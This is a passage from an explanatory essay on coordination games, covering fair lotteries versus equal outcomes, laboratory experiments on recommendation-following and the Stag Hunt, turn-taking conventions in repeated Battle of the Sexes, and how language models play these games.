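The opposite dispute is whether equal chances matter when the results are bound to be unequal. Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism in 1955 by assuming that society's preferences, like each person's, follow the rules of expected payoffs. Under one of these rules, the independence axiom, two equally good options remain equally good when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. If society is indifferent between Bach and Stravinsky, then a fair coin toss between them is only as good as an even mixture of Bach and Bach, which is the same as sending both players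 to Bach outright.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives player 2 a chance. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) presents a version of his example in which one lottery delivers policy 1 for certain and the other delivers each of two policies with probability 1/2. A utilitarian who weighs two people equally is indifferent, but basic fairness favours the second lottery. Diamond accepted the independence axiom for a person's own choices but rejected it for society's. The other three criteria also favour the toss when applied ex ante.

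*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts what followed. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society should follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Amartya Sen answered that he did not think a higher standard of rationality meant the independence axiom. The 2023 paper adds that "higher" is an odd description, because under Harsanyi's axioms society must rank a gamble that affects only one person exactly as that person does, so it can never be more cautious about people's money than they are themselves.

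Another objection to Diamond is that the tossing would never end. If the toss sends the players to Bach, player 2 can point out that society prefers a coin toss to the certainty of Bach, and ask for another one. The economist Mark Machina answered this in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to choosing between them, but she can refuse the loser a second toss because that child has already had a fair chance. Her preference is consistent as long as it takes past chances into account.

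The philosopher John Broome explained why they might count. On his account, fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of those claims. If two people have equal claims to the only available kidney, nobody can satisfy both claims. Giving each an equal chance through a lottery is a partial substitute, fairer than simply choosing one of them but less fair than giving both what they need. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) places Broome's work among the main attempts to deal with the tension that Diamond identified.

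In the three-concert game, Broome's account makes Mozart the fairest choice, because it satisfies both players equally. But Broome treats fairness as one consideration to weigh against others, and choosing Mozart lowers each player's average payoff by 0.1. His account explains what the players gain in fairness but leaves open whether that gain justifies the loss. *On the fair division of a random object* notes that ex ante fairness is easier to defend if people face the same decision many times, since the results then tend to even out.

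Broome also showed how to side with Diamond without giving up the independence axiom. Going to Bach after losing a fair toss is a different outcome for player 2 from going because someone decreed it. Suppose that being passed over without a chance is a harm worth 0.3. Then Bach by decree gives payoffs of (3, 1.7), which sum to 4.7, while the toss still has a sum of 5. A utilitarian now prefers the toss, and this violates no axiom because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two decrees.

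Without a limit on redescribing outcomes, anyone could rescue the axiom from any counterexample. Broome therefore allowed two outcomes to count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Even with this limit, redescribing outcomes means that the numbers in a game's payoff table no longer contain everything that matters. They also have to depend on how the players arrived at the outcome.

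### When the loser of the toss walks away

Unequal results can also affect whether people follow a recommendation. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested this with 288 participants, mostly undergraduates, at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Each played one of six versions of Battle of the Sexes. Two players each chose A or B and earned money only if their choices differed. The one who chose A then got M Turkish lira, and the one who chose B got a smaller amount, n. Relabelling one player's actions turns this into the usual form of the game.

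Participants played 27 rounds with changing partners. In nine of them, a computer suggested A to one player and B to the other, and both knew that the other had received the opposite suggestion. Each player was equally likely to receive either suggestion, so the procedure was as fair as a coin toss.

| Payoffs M and n | Cut-off n/(M − n) | Followed the unfavourable suggestion | Followed the favourable suggestion |
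|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 2.33 | 84% | 92% |
| 13 and 7 | 1.17 | 79% | 87% |
| 10 and 4 | 0.67 | 67% | 94% |
| 7 and 1 | 0.17 | 58% | 91% |
| 10 and 1 | 0.11 | 47% | 87% |
| 13 and 1 | 0.08 | 41% | 92% |

People nearly always followed the favourable suggestion. They followed the unfavourable one less often when it left them further behind the other player or when they lost less by disobeying. The favoured players knew what to do, so the failures didn't come from confusion about which outcome the computer had picked.

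The cut-off comes from a model of people who dislike having less than others, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt introduced in 1999. Suppose a player subtracts from their own earnings a weight α times the amount by which the other player is ahead. A player who receives the unfavourable suggestion, and expects the other to follow the favourable one, values obeying at n − α(M − n). Disobeying leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0. The player obeys if

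n − α(M − n) ≥ 0, which means α ≤ n/(M − n).

With payoffs of 13 and 1, someone whose α is 1/2 values obeying at 1 − 6 = −5 and would rather both got nothing. With 10 and 7, the same person values obeying at 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. The obedience rates in the table follow the same order as the cut-offs, and their sizes also roughly fit the theory. Fehr and Schmidt estimated from earlier experiments that α is at most 1/2 for 60% of people and at most 1 for 90%. That predicts obedience of between 60% and 90% at payoffs of 10 and 4, where the actual rate was 67%. It also predicts at least 90% in the two mildest games, where the actual rates were somewhat lower.

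However, doubt about the other player would produce the same order. If the other follows the favourable suggestion with probability q, obeying the unfavourable one earns qn on average and disobeying earns (1 − q)M. A player who cares only about money should obey if the other's chance of disobeying is at most n/(M + n). This limit is 41% at payoffs of 10 and 7 but only 7% at 13 and 1. In that second game 8% of favoured players disobeyed, so ignoring the unfavourable suggestion would have earned slightly more on average.

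The other results suggest that doubt is not the whole explanation. In nine further rounds, the computer made suggestions only if one of the two players, chosen at random, asked for them. When the payoffs were 10 and 1, favoured players followed the suggestion 98% of the time. Unfavoured players would have earned 0.98 on average by obeying and 0.18 by disobeying, but only half obeyed. Unless they badly misjudged the favoured players, those who disobeyed gave up money to avoid earning less than the other player.

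Players asked for suggestions 78% of the time, and about as often in the most unequal games as in the mildest. Anbarcı and colleagues had expected otherwise. They used an extended model by Kota Saito in which people give weight δ to equal chances and 1 − δ to equal results. A fair toss is then worth

(M + n)/2 − (1 − δ) × α(M − n)/2

to someone who intends to obey. If the concert payoffs were sums of money, a player with an α of 1/2 and a δ of 1/2 would value the toss between Bach and Stravinsky at 2.375 and would prefer Mozart at 2.4.

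Anbarcı and colleagues concluded that δ was close to 1 when people decided whether to ask, and suggested that people failed to foresee how they would feel about losing. That would mean people judge a toss ex ante when they agree to it and ex post when they have to honour it. Another possible explanation is that some players asked while intending to obey only favourable suggestions, since asking didn't commit them. Players who had asked for the suggestion were not statistically significantly more likely to obey it than players whose partner had asked.

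The fair coin is therefore self-enforcing only if the loser still prefers the match to a mismatch after taking the inequality into account. For payoffs of 3 and 2, the cut-off is 2, so few people would refuse. At 13 and 1, many would, and for them the game is no longer a Battle of the Sexes. The suggestions helped even at these payoffs. If partners chose independently, the rates above imply that pairs matched about 42% of the time, compared with 30% in rounds without suggestions.

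### Unequal chances matter less

If unequal results put people off, an unfair lottery might too. Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017), in *Fairness versus efficiency*, changed the lottery and kept the payoffs fixed. Their participants played a Volunteer's Dilemma, in which a volunteer always gets 5. A player who doesn't volunteer gets 10 if the other does and nothing otherwise, so each would rather the other volunteered. In the mixed equilibrium, each volunteers half the time and gets 5 on average.

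In one version, the computer recommended each of the two good outcomes with equal probability, so both players could expect 7.5. In another, it recommended player 1's favourite 90% of the time, so player 1 could expect 9.5 and player 2 only 5.5. Participants kept the same role for 30 rounds and saw no results until the end. Recommendations improved efficiency in both versions. Participants were not significantly less likely to follow them when the chances were unequal, but they were more pessimistic about whether others would.

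People followed the recommendation to volunteer more often than the recommendation not to, even though volunteering was the worse role. This reverses the Istanbul pattern, and the payoffs suggest why. A volunteer is sure of 5. A player who follows the advice not to volunteer gets 10 or nothing, and does better on average than a volunteer only if the other player obeys more than half the time. In the Istanbul games, the disadvantaged role was never safe, and its payoff was often tiny. With payoffs of 10 and 5, the formula for the cut-off gives 1, so few people should have resented volunteering enough to refuse.

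Kurz and colleagues also cite earlier experiments that found some effect of unequal chances. John Van Huyck and colleagues reported in 1992 that people were more likely to follow announcements that gave everyone the same average payoff over a session. Gary Bolton and colleagues found in 2005 that people accepted low offers more readily if a fair lottery had produced them than if a biased one had. People evidently notice whether a lottery is fair, but most accept a biased one when refusing means losing the whole gain from coordination.

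### Payoff against risk in the Stag Hunt

In all the games above, the good equilibria favour different players or tie. A symmetric game can also have two equilibria that treat the players identically, with one better for both. The standard example, the Stag Hunt, comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch hares alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
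|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, since a hunter who switches alone falls from 4 to 3. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, since a hunter who switches alone falls from 2 to 0. Both equilibria are symmetric, so symmetry doesn't determine which one to play, and a coin toss between them would give each player 3, which is worse than always hunting stag. This is neither a bargaining problem nor a pure coordination problem, because only one of the equilibria is Pareto-optimal. Every welfare function that increases when both players gain ranks (4, 4) highest.

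Welfare functions score an equilibrium as if the players were certain to reach it. Suppose a hunter believes that the other will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then gives 4p on average, and hunting hare gives 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Stag is at least as good as hare only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare.

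Harsanyi and Selten (1988) named the two considerations. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Risk dominance compares how much each player would lose by abandoning each equilibrium alone. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one for which the product of the two players' losses is larger. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant, while stag is payoff-dominant.

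van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, explain the reasoning behind the definition. Imagine an observer who knows that each hunter has some belief p about the other but has no idea what it is, and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A hunter goes for stag only if p is above 2/3, so the observer expects each of them to hunt stag with probability 1/3. If the hunters reason like the observer, each expects the other to hunt stag a third of the time, and hare is clearly better.

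Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so their full theory selects stag. They knew this was hard to justify. The usual defence is that the hunters would persuade each other to hunt stag if they could talk, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson replied that this comes close to assuming that the hunters reason as a group, when the theory is supposed to explain what individuals do. They described a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet but costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is worthwhile only if the stranger is at least 90% likely to accept, and they thought many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

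Talk may be of little use in the Stag Hunt anyway, as Aumann argued in 1990. Even a hunter who intends to hunt hare would promise to hunt stag, because he gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 otherwise, so the promise carries no information.

The risk also depends on what the hunters care about. A utilitarian hunter compares total payoffs. If the other hunts stag with probability p, the expected total is 8p + 3(1 − p) after choosing stag and 3p + 4(1 − p) after choosing hare, so stag is better when p is above 1/6. For a hunter who wants to maximize the smaller payoff, stag is better when p is above 1/3. If two players both follow one of these criteria, and each knows that the other follows it too, they need much less confidence in each other to hunt stag than two selfish players do.

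### How a little uncertainty selects the safer equilibrium

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1990) gave an argument for risk dominance that doesn't rely on an imagined observer. They assumed that the players are slightly unsure about the payoffs. Suppose hunting hare is worth h if the other hunter also hunts hare and h + 1 if the other hunts stag, so h is 2 in the table above. If the other hunts stag with probability p, the expected payoff from stag exceeds that from hare by 4p − (h + p) = 3p − h. If h is above 3, hare is better whatever the other does, and if h is below 0, stag is. If h is between 0 and 3, the game has two equilibria.

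Now suppose that h could be anything over a wide range, and that each hunter sees it with a small private error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The argument then proceeds in steps:

- A hunter whose estimate is above 3 hunts hare, whatever the other does.
- A hunter whose estimate is exactly 3 thinks it equally likely that the other's estimate is higher or lower. If it is higher, the other hunts hare. So p is at most 1/2, stag is worth at most 1.5 − 3 more than hare, and this hunter hunts hare too.
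- The same must be true for estimates slightly below 3, so the point above which everyone hunts hare moves down. At any such point k, a hunter who estimates exactly k still has a p of at most 1/2 and hunts hare if 1.5 − k is negative. The point keeps moving down until it reaches 1.5.
- Starting from estimates below 0, the same reasoning shows that everyone hunts stag up to 1.5.

The only remaining pattern of behaviour is for hunters to go for stag if their estimate of h is below 1.5 and for hare if it is above. Since h is 2 in the original game, both hunt hare. Risk dominance also switches at 1.5, because the required belief h/3 is 1/2 there. The result holds however small the errors are. Small errors barely affect what a hunter thinks hares are worth, but they make it impossible to be sure what the other hunter thinks the first one thinks.

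The argument works only if h could have been above 3, even when the players know it is close to 2, because the reasoning starts from the cases in which one action is always better and extends to the others. Van Damme and Carlsson also found that different forms of uncertainty about the payoffs can lead to very different results.

Theories that agree for two players diverge for larger groups. Suppose ten hunters must all take part to catch a stag worth 1 to each, while hunting hare guarantees a hunter a payoff of x. Werner Güth's proposal, which keeps the product rule, selects stag if x is below 0.5, however many hunters there are. Under Harsanyi and Selten's approach, each hunter expects each of the others to hunt stag with probability 1 − x, so stag is risk-dominant only if x is below (1 − x)⁹, or about 0.18. If the hunters instead estimate the payoffs with small private errors, a hunter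 whose estimate is at the dividing point between stag and hare is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten estimates. The chance that all nine others are on the stag side is therefore 1/10, so hunters choose stag only if x is below 0.1.

### What people do

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), Brown University undergraduates played sixteen Stag Hunts at once, with a new partner in each of 15 periods. In every game, two players who chose stag got 90 each, and two who chose hare got 60 each. The payoffs when one chose stag and the other hare varied between games. The table shows five of the games. The third column gives the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still the better choice, called the basin of attraction of stag. Stag is risk-dominant when this probability is above one half.

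| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Basin of stag | Chose stag, period 1 | Chose stag, period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.56 | 63% | 57% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

In the second game, as in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, hunting stag is worthwhile only if a player believes the other will do so with a probability of at least 2/3. Nearly half the participants began by hunting stag, but almost all of them had stopped by the end. Risk dominance predicts this result, but it is unreliable in other games. Stag is risk-dominant in the third game, yet fewer people chose it at the end than in the first game, where hare is risk-dominant. In the fourth game, one group of participants ended up choosing stag more than 90% of the time, while another fell below 20%.

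Across all sixteen games, and in data that Dal Bó and colleagues collected from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants, people chose stag more often when its basin was larger. Paying participants in lottery tickets, a method meant to remove the effect of their attitudes to risk, made no difference. So the main obstacle to choosing stag seems to be uncertainty about what the other player will do.

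Participants chose stag considerably more often when they played a single game in each period instead of sixteen. In one such game, with a basin of 0.38, the share choosing stag rose with experience to a high level even though hare was risk-dominant. Making the single game more complicated, with five actions instead of two, did not bring the rate back down. The 10% in the table therefore probably understates how often people would choose stag in the same game played alone.

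Players can also try to make the stag more attractive. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) let over 600 people pay to raise the payoff from a joint task before each round of a Stag Hunt. Each increase lasted for the rest of the match. With a higher payoff, a player needs less confidence that the other will choose the joint task, but the money is wasted if the pair then fails to coordinate. Most pairs coordinated on the joint task, though they invested less than would have been best for both. The evidence also suggests that paying for the increase signalled an intention to choose the joint task, which a promise alone can't do reliably.

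### Language models that know they face a copy

A hunter can more easily believe that the other will choose stag if the two are known to think the same way. If both players are certain to make the same choice, the only possible results are (4, 4) and (2, 2), so stag is better. Philosophers and game theorists call this reasoning superrationality.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested it with thirteen language models. Each model was told that the other player was running the same model, and the two copies played one round without communicating. The score was 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium (both hunting hare in the table above) and 1 for the best joint result. In the Stag Hunt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and two small models that anyone can download, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In the game with payoffs of 4,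 3, 2 and 0, scores of 0.7 to 0.9 would mean that each copy hunts stag about 87% to 96% of the time, well above the 67% at which hunting stag becomes worthwhile.

Similarity hurt some models in Battle of the Sexes. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, where −1 is the worst possible result. When two copies of a model use the same reasoning and each choose their own favourite concert, they go to different concerts.

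*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a Stag Hunt with payoffs of exactly 4, 3, 2 and 0. Across six coordination games combined, the models made matching choices in 62% to 85% of rounds. Two players who both hunt hare also count as matching, so these figures don't show how often the models took the risk of hunting stag.

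In larger groups, models also respond to what they see others do. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of identical models play repeated Stag Hunts, announcing their choices in turn. Hunting stag paid 4 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, while hare always paid 2. In one setting, at least three of five players had to hunt stag for it to succeed. If the players chose independently, each would need to believe only that each of the others had about a 39% chance of hunting stag for stag to pay as much on average as hare.

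The researchers then secretly reversed some members' choices, both in the announcements and in the result. With one of the five reversed, the group succeeded 97% of the time. With four reversed, it succeeded 12% of the time, although the models' original choices would have succeeded in 78% of rounds. So most of the drop came from the reversals. But the remaining models also hunted stag less often as the share of reversed announcements grew, and when many announcements were false, their choices followed the publicly reported choices more closely than the real ones.

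## Taking turns: repeated play as a substitute for a coin

Two people who go to a concert together every week can take turns instead of tossing a coin, going to Bach one week and Stravinsky the next. Over ten weeks, each gets their favourite five times. A weekly coin toss would give them equal chances, but it would split the ten weeks evenly only about a quarter of the time.

Taking turns is hard to start. If both players alternate but each begins with their own favourite, they go to different concerts every week. The same happens if each begins with the other's favourite. Without a coin or a conversation, they need some other way to decide whose favourite comes first, and in a symmetric game nothing distinguishes the players beforehand.

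### How the past tells the players apart

Crawford and Haller's 1990 paper, *Learning How to Cooperate*, offered a solution for pure coordination problems. The players choose at random until they happen to do different things, and from then on they use that difference to coordinate.

Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, mentions a telephone line that drops while two people are talking. If one rings back and the other waits, they reconnect, and neither minds who rings. If both ring, both find the line engaged, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. With nothing to tell them apart, the best they can do is each ring with probability 1/2, which reconnects them half the time.

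Suppose they reconnect and the line drops again. One of them rang last time and the other waited. If both follow the rule "whoever rang last time rings again", one rings and the other waits, so they are certain to reconnect. If both had rung or both had waited, their histories would be identical and they would have to choose at random again.

Suppose each reconnection is worth 1 and there are two rounds. People who ignore the past have an expected payoff of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. People who follow the rule are certain to reconnect in the second round after a success and have an even chance after a failure, so they reconnect in that round with probability 3/4. Their expected payoff is 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25. The advantage grows in a longer game, because a pair that follows the rule never fails again after its first success.

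### Two conventions that are equally good

Crawford and Haller noted that the players could also keep coordinating by swapping roles each time, so that whoever waited last time now rings. In a pure coordination problem, swapping is just as good as repeating. Sanjeev Goyal and Maarten Janssen objected in 1996 that the players then have to coordinate on a convention, and Bhaskar restated the point with a table of the players' total payoffs over two rounds.

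| | Repeat | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 1.25, 1.25 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Switch | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.25, 1.25 |

(Bhaskar's table has 1.5 where this one has 1.25, which seems to be a slip, as the chances of reconnecting are 1/2 and 3/4, which add up to 1.25.) Two people with different conventions fail in the second round whenever they succeeded in the first, so they do worse than people who ignore the past. The table has the same form as Pure Coordination, so the players now face the original problem when choosing a convention. If they choose one at random, they expect (1.25 + 0.75)/2 = 1, the same as with no convention.

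The objection assumes that players can choose between conventions only by their payoffs. People who have just succeeded may well find it more natural to do the same thing again. Bhaskar accepts that players who expect the past to continue would have an easier time than perfectly rational ones, and that history can help more when there are at least three options. If two friends both happen to try exit 4 at a station with ten exits, exit 4 becomes the only one with a history, and "go somewhere else" leaves nine candidates. If the station had only two exits, "go somewhere else" would also identify a single exit.

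### A small conflict of interest breaks the tie

Bhaskar's main result is that the tie disappears if the players disagree even slightly about which outcome is better. In a Battle of the Sexes where the two matches have payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3), a player can insist, by going to their own favourite concert, or give way, by going to the other's. They meet only if one insists and the other gives way, and then the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 1.

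When played once, this game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player insists with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 0.75. Suppose the players instead play twice and value both rounds equally. If they fail to meet in the first round, their histories are the same, so they play the mixed equilibrium in the second. If they do meet, they follow a convention in the second round.

| First round | Total if they repeat | Total if they switch |
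|---|---|---|
| Insist, and the other gives way | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Give way, and the other insists | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Both insist or both give way | 0 + 0.75 | 0 + 0.75 |

If the players will repeat the outcome of their first meeting, getting one's own way in the first round is worth 4 more than giving way, so both insist too often. If they will switch roles instead, it doesn't matter who gets their way first, and the first round becomes a pure coordination problem.

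To find how often players insist under the repeating convention, let p be the probability that the other player insists. Insisting then yields 0.75p + 6(1 − p) on average, and giving way yields 2p + 0.75(1 − p). These are equal when p = 21/26, or about 81%. Under the switching convention, the same calculation gives exactly 1/2.

| Rule | Insist in round 1 | Meet in round 1 | Expected total for each player |
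|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 50% | 50% | 2.375 |
| Repeat | 81% | 31% | 1.76 |
| Ignore the past | 75% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Toss a shared coin each round | – | 100% | 4 |

Every meeting gives the players a total of 4, so the ranking of the conventions depends only on how often the players meet. Players who repeat the outcome of a meeting meet less often in the first round than players who ignore the past, because more is at stake, but they make up for it in the second. Two rounds are too few for any convention to do nearly as well as the coin.

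The result also holds for impatient players. If a payoff in the second round counts d times as much as one in the first, the advantage of insisting successfully is 2(1 + d) if the players repeat and 2(1 − d) if they switch. The advantage is always smaller when they switch, so they choose more evenly and meet more often.

Switching is the better convention however small the conflict, but the gain may be small. With payoffs of 1.1 and 1, players who switch expect 1.312 over two rounds and players who repeat expect 1.309. Bhaskar assumes that players will find and follow the symmetric equilibrium that is best for both. The same assumption selects stag in the Stag Hunt, and a gain of 0.003 is a weak reason to trust it. At payoffs of 3 and 1, the gain is large enough that players might notice it.

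Bhaskar extended the result to other symmetric games in which the players do best by doing different things, including Chicken. In Chicken, payoffs can depend heavily on whether the players swap roles after an unequal first round. With the earlier payoffs of 7 each if both swerve, 9 and 3 if only one does, and 0 each if they crash, two rounds of the mixed equilibrium give each player 10.8. If the players know they will swap roles, swerving in the first round is best whatever the other does. Both swerve, and each expects 7 + 5.4 = 12.4, slightly more than two public coin tosses would give. If they know they will keep the same roles, each goes straight about 90% of the time in the first round, so they crash with probability of about 82% and each expects only 6.6 over the two rounds.

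Following precedent thus has a drawback when people can anticipate the precedent. Bhaskar's example is pollution permits that governments hand out in proportion to past emissions. Firms that expect such a scheme have a reason to pollute more before it starts.

### Longer games

With more than two rounds, several ways of sharing can be equally fair. Suppose the players of a four-round game are perfectly patient and coordinate on player 1's favourite in the first round. They share equally if player 1 gets the favourite once more, in any of the three remaining rounds. A ten-round game has 126 such schedules. Two players who both want equal shares can still fail to coordinate if they have different schedules in mind. In the four-round game, if one alternates and the other expects a single swap halfway through, they fail to coordinate in two rounds.

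Impatience usually leaves only one best schedule. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the player who gets their way earns 3 while the other earns 1. The table shows how far ahead the player who got their way first is after four rounds.

| Whose favourite, in order | Lasting advantage of player 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0.04 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.36 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.72 |

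Simple alternation favors player 1, who always gets the earlier and more valuable round of each pair. A better schedule gives player 2 two turns in a row, which almost cancels the advantage of going first. Bhaskar proved that a game with a fixed number of rounds has a single best convention for all but finitely many values of d, because two schedules can tie only if d solves a particular equation.

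In a game that never ends, the best convention depends on whether the discount factor d is above 1/2. At 1/2, all the later rounds together count for as much as the first, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the only fair arrangement is for the player who got their way in the first round to give way for ever. Below 1/2, even that doesn't fully compensate the other player, but it is still the best convention. Above 1/2, infinitely many schedules make the players exactly equal. For example, they can keep a running total and favour whoever is behind. Patient players therefore face the original difficulty of choosing among equilibria again, which Bhaskar called "a formidable one".

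The difficulty looks smaller once the payoffs are calculated. If d is 0.9, the best conventions are worth 18.18 to each player and simple alternation is worth 18.11, while a coin toss in every round is worth 20. Players can settle on alternation as the simplest schedule as long as they expect each other to find it simple, and they lose less than half a percent compared with the best conventions.

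### Do people take turns?

People who play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly with the same partner often alternate between its two pure equilibria, even though many other schedules are also equilibria in theory. Most of the fixed pairs without announcements did so in Duffy, Lai and Lim's experiment.

Players find it easier to take turns when they can see each other move. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone with a game called Battle of the Exes. If the two players go to different places, the one at the better place gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go to the same place, both get nothing. When players moved towards their destinations in real time instead of choosing simultaneously, many more pairs took turns, and some alternated almost perfectly. A player who sees the other heading for the better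 place can switch to the other one in time, so the players can break the symmetry within a round instead of waiting until they happen to choose different places.

Information that ranks the players can have the opposite effect. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) told participants how intelligent they and their partners were. This disrupted coordination in a Battle of the Sexes with fairly equal payoffs, because the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. The scores could have settled who got their preferred outcome first, but the more intelligent players seem to have treated them as a reason to get it every time.

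### Language models in the repeated game

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested five models from 2022 and 2023, the strongest being OpenAI's GPT-4. The game lasted ten rounds, and when both players chose the same option, one received 10 and the other 7. The models played one another and simple programs, including one that alternated between the two options, starting with the model's favourite.

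GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round against this program, so the two matched in half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points, but would have earned 85 by following the pattern. Changing the names of the options, the units of payoff, the cover story or the size of the payoffs did not make it alternate.

GPT-4 could recognize the pattern but didn't act on it. When the researchers asked it to predict the other player's next move while it played, its predictions were right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it only observed the game. When they had it predict that move and then choose its own in light of the prediction, it alternated from round 5 and matched the program in 80% of rounds.

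Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without this prompting. People matched the prompted version more often, earned about 0.7 points more per round, and were more likely to believe they were playing a person.

The same experiment also paired two copies of the alternating program, with no language model involved. Each copy began with the other's favourite, and they never matched in ten rounds. A program that always responds to the same history in the same way can't break the symmetry with its own copy, however well it takes turns with others.

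Other early results suggest that models don't share a single convention. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, with instructions in five languages. Across this game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcomes depended on the model, the language, and the personality assigned to each player.

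Evidence on newer models is harder to interpret. In April 2026 Affonso tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and reported matching rates of 62% to 85%, but these rates combine results from six games. Two are versions of Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. The other four are two Stag Hunts, one game with a focal point, and Matching Pennies. Affonso gives no separate rate for Battle of the Sexes, although the data are public.

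Even a separate rate might not show whether the models took turns. In Battle of the Sexes, their opponents included programs that always chose the first option, always chose the second, or alternated. A model that matched the two constant programs but always chose its own favourite against the alternating one could match in 83% of rounds without taking turns. The nine strongest models played only against such programs, once in each condition, so the study doesn't show whether two of them would learn to alternate with each other. The sixteen others, mostly smaller, did play one another and themselves.

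Agents can reach an equilibrium without taking turns. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) studies when agents that reason about each other converge on Nash equilibrium play, and one of its tests is a repeated Battle of the Sexes. Always meeting at the same place is an equilibrium of that game too, and it favours the same player every time.

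Papadopoulos and colleagues designed measures that detect this difference. Most fairness scores compare the players' total rewards and ignore the order of wins. A five-five split of ten rounds gets the same score whether the players alternated, swapped once halfway through or won in random order. The new measures compare the order of play with perfect alternation, in which each of n players gets the prize once every n rounds.

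The researchers applied these measures to programs that learned by trial and error, not to language models. The programs competed in a game for a single prize. A player who reaches the prize alone wins all of it, a partial tie yields a small share, and everyone gets nothing if all arrive together. The usual fairness scores were often above 0.9, which suggests excellent sharing. But the programs did worse than players who moved at random on all six measures of alternation. On one measure, the shortfall for programs without memory of earlier rounds grew from 20% with two players to 92% with ten.

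Patient players who know how long the game will last do equally well by alternating or by swapping halfway through, so a low score for alternation doesn't always mean that they have lost anything. Regular turns matter more if the players are impatient or the game might end at any time.

### When turns are a poor substitute

Players who meet only once or change partners every round have no shared history to use for taking turns. In the game with payoffs of 3 and 1, each then expects 0.75, compared with 2 from a coin toss.

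Taking turns still works when the players know which round is last, although a known final round often undermines cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player whose turn it is to give way in the last round gets 1 by doing so and nothing by insisting. Taking turns is self-enforcing for the same reason as following the coin, which is that neither player gains by deviating alone.

Taking turns works less well when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the second of two concerts matters three times as much as the first, so that meeting there pays 9 and 3. If the players take turns, the one who gets their way first ends up with 3 + 3 = 6 and the other with 1 + 9 = 10, so both want to give way first. Each then insists a third of the time in the first round, and they meet in that round with probability 44%. Each expects 4.8 in total, compared with 8 from tossing a coin for each concert.

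If nobody can predict which occasions will be important, the players can start by taking equal turns, but whoever's turn falls on the important one gets most of the benefit. They can correct this later by keeping a running total of each player's benefits, provided enough rounds remain. A coin toss gives both players the same chance on every occasion, whatever is at stake.

An uncertain end has the same effect as impatience. If the game continues after each round with probability d, a payoff in the next round is worth d times as much as one now, and Bhaskar's formulas apply unchanged. When d is at least 1/2, the best conventions make the players indifferent about who goes first, so they coordinate in the first round with probability 1/2. If they succeed, they do as well from that round on as they would with a coin; otherwise they lose the round and start again. If C is what a coin toss in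 every round is worth, turn-taking is worth V = C/2 + dV/2, so V = C/(2 − d).

| Chance of another round | Best convention as a share of the coin's value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 1/4 | 53% |
| 1/2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 99% |

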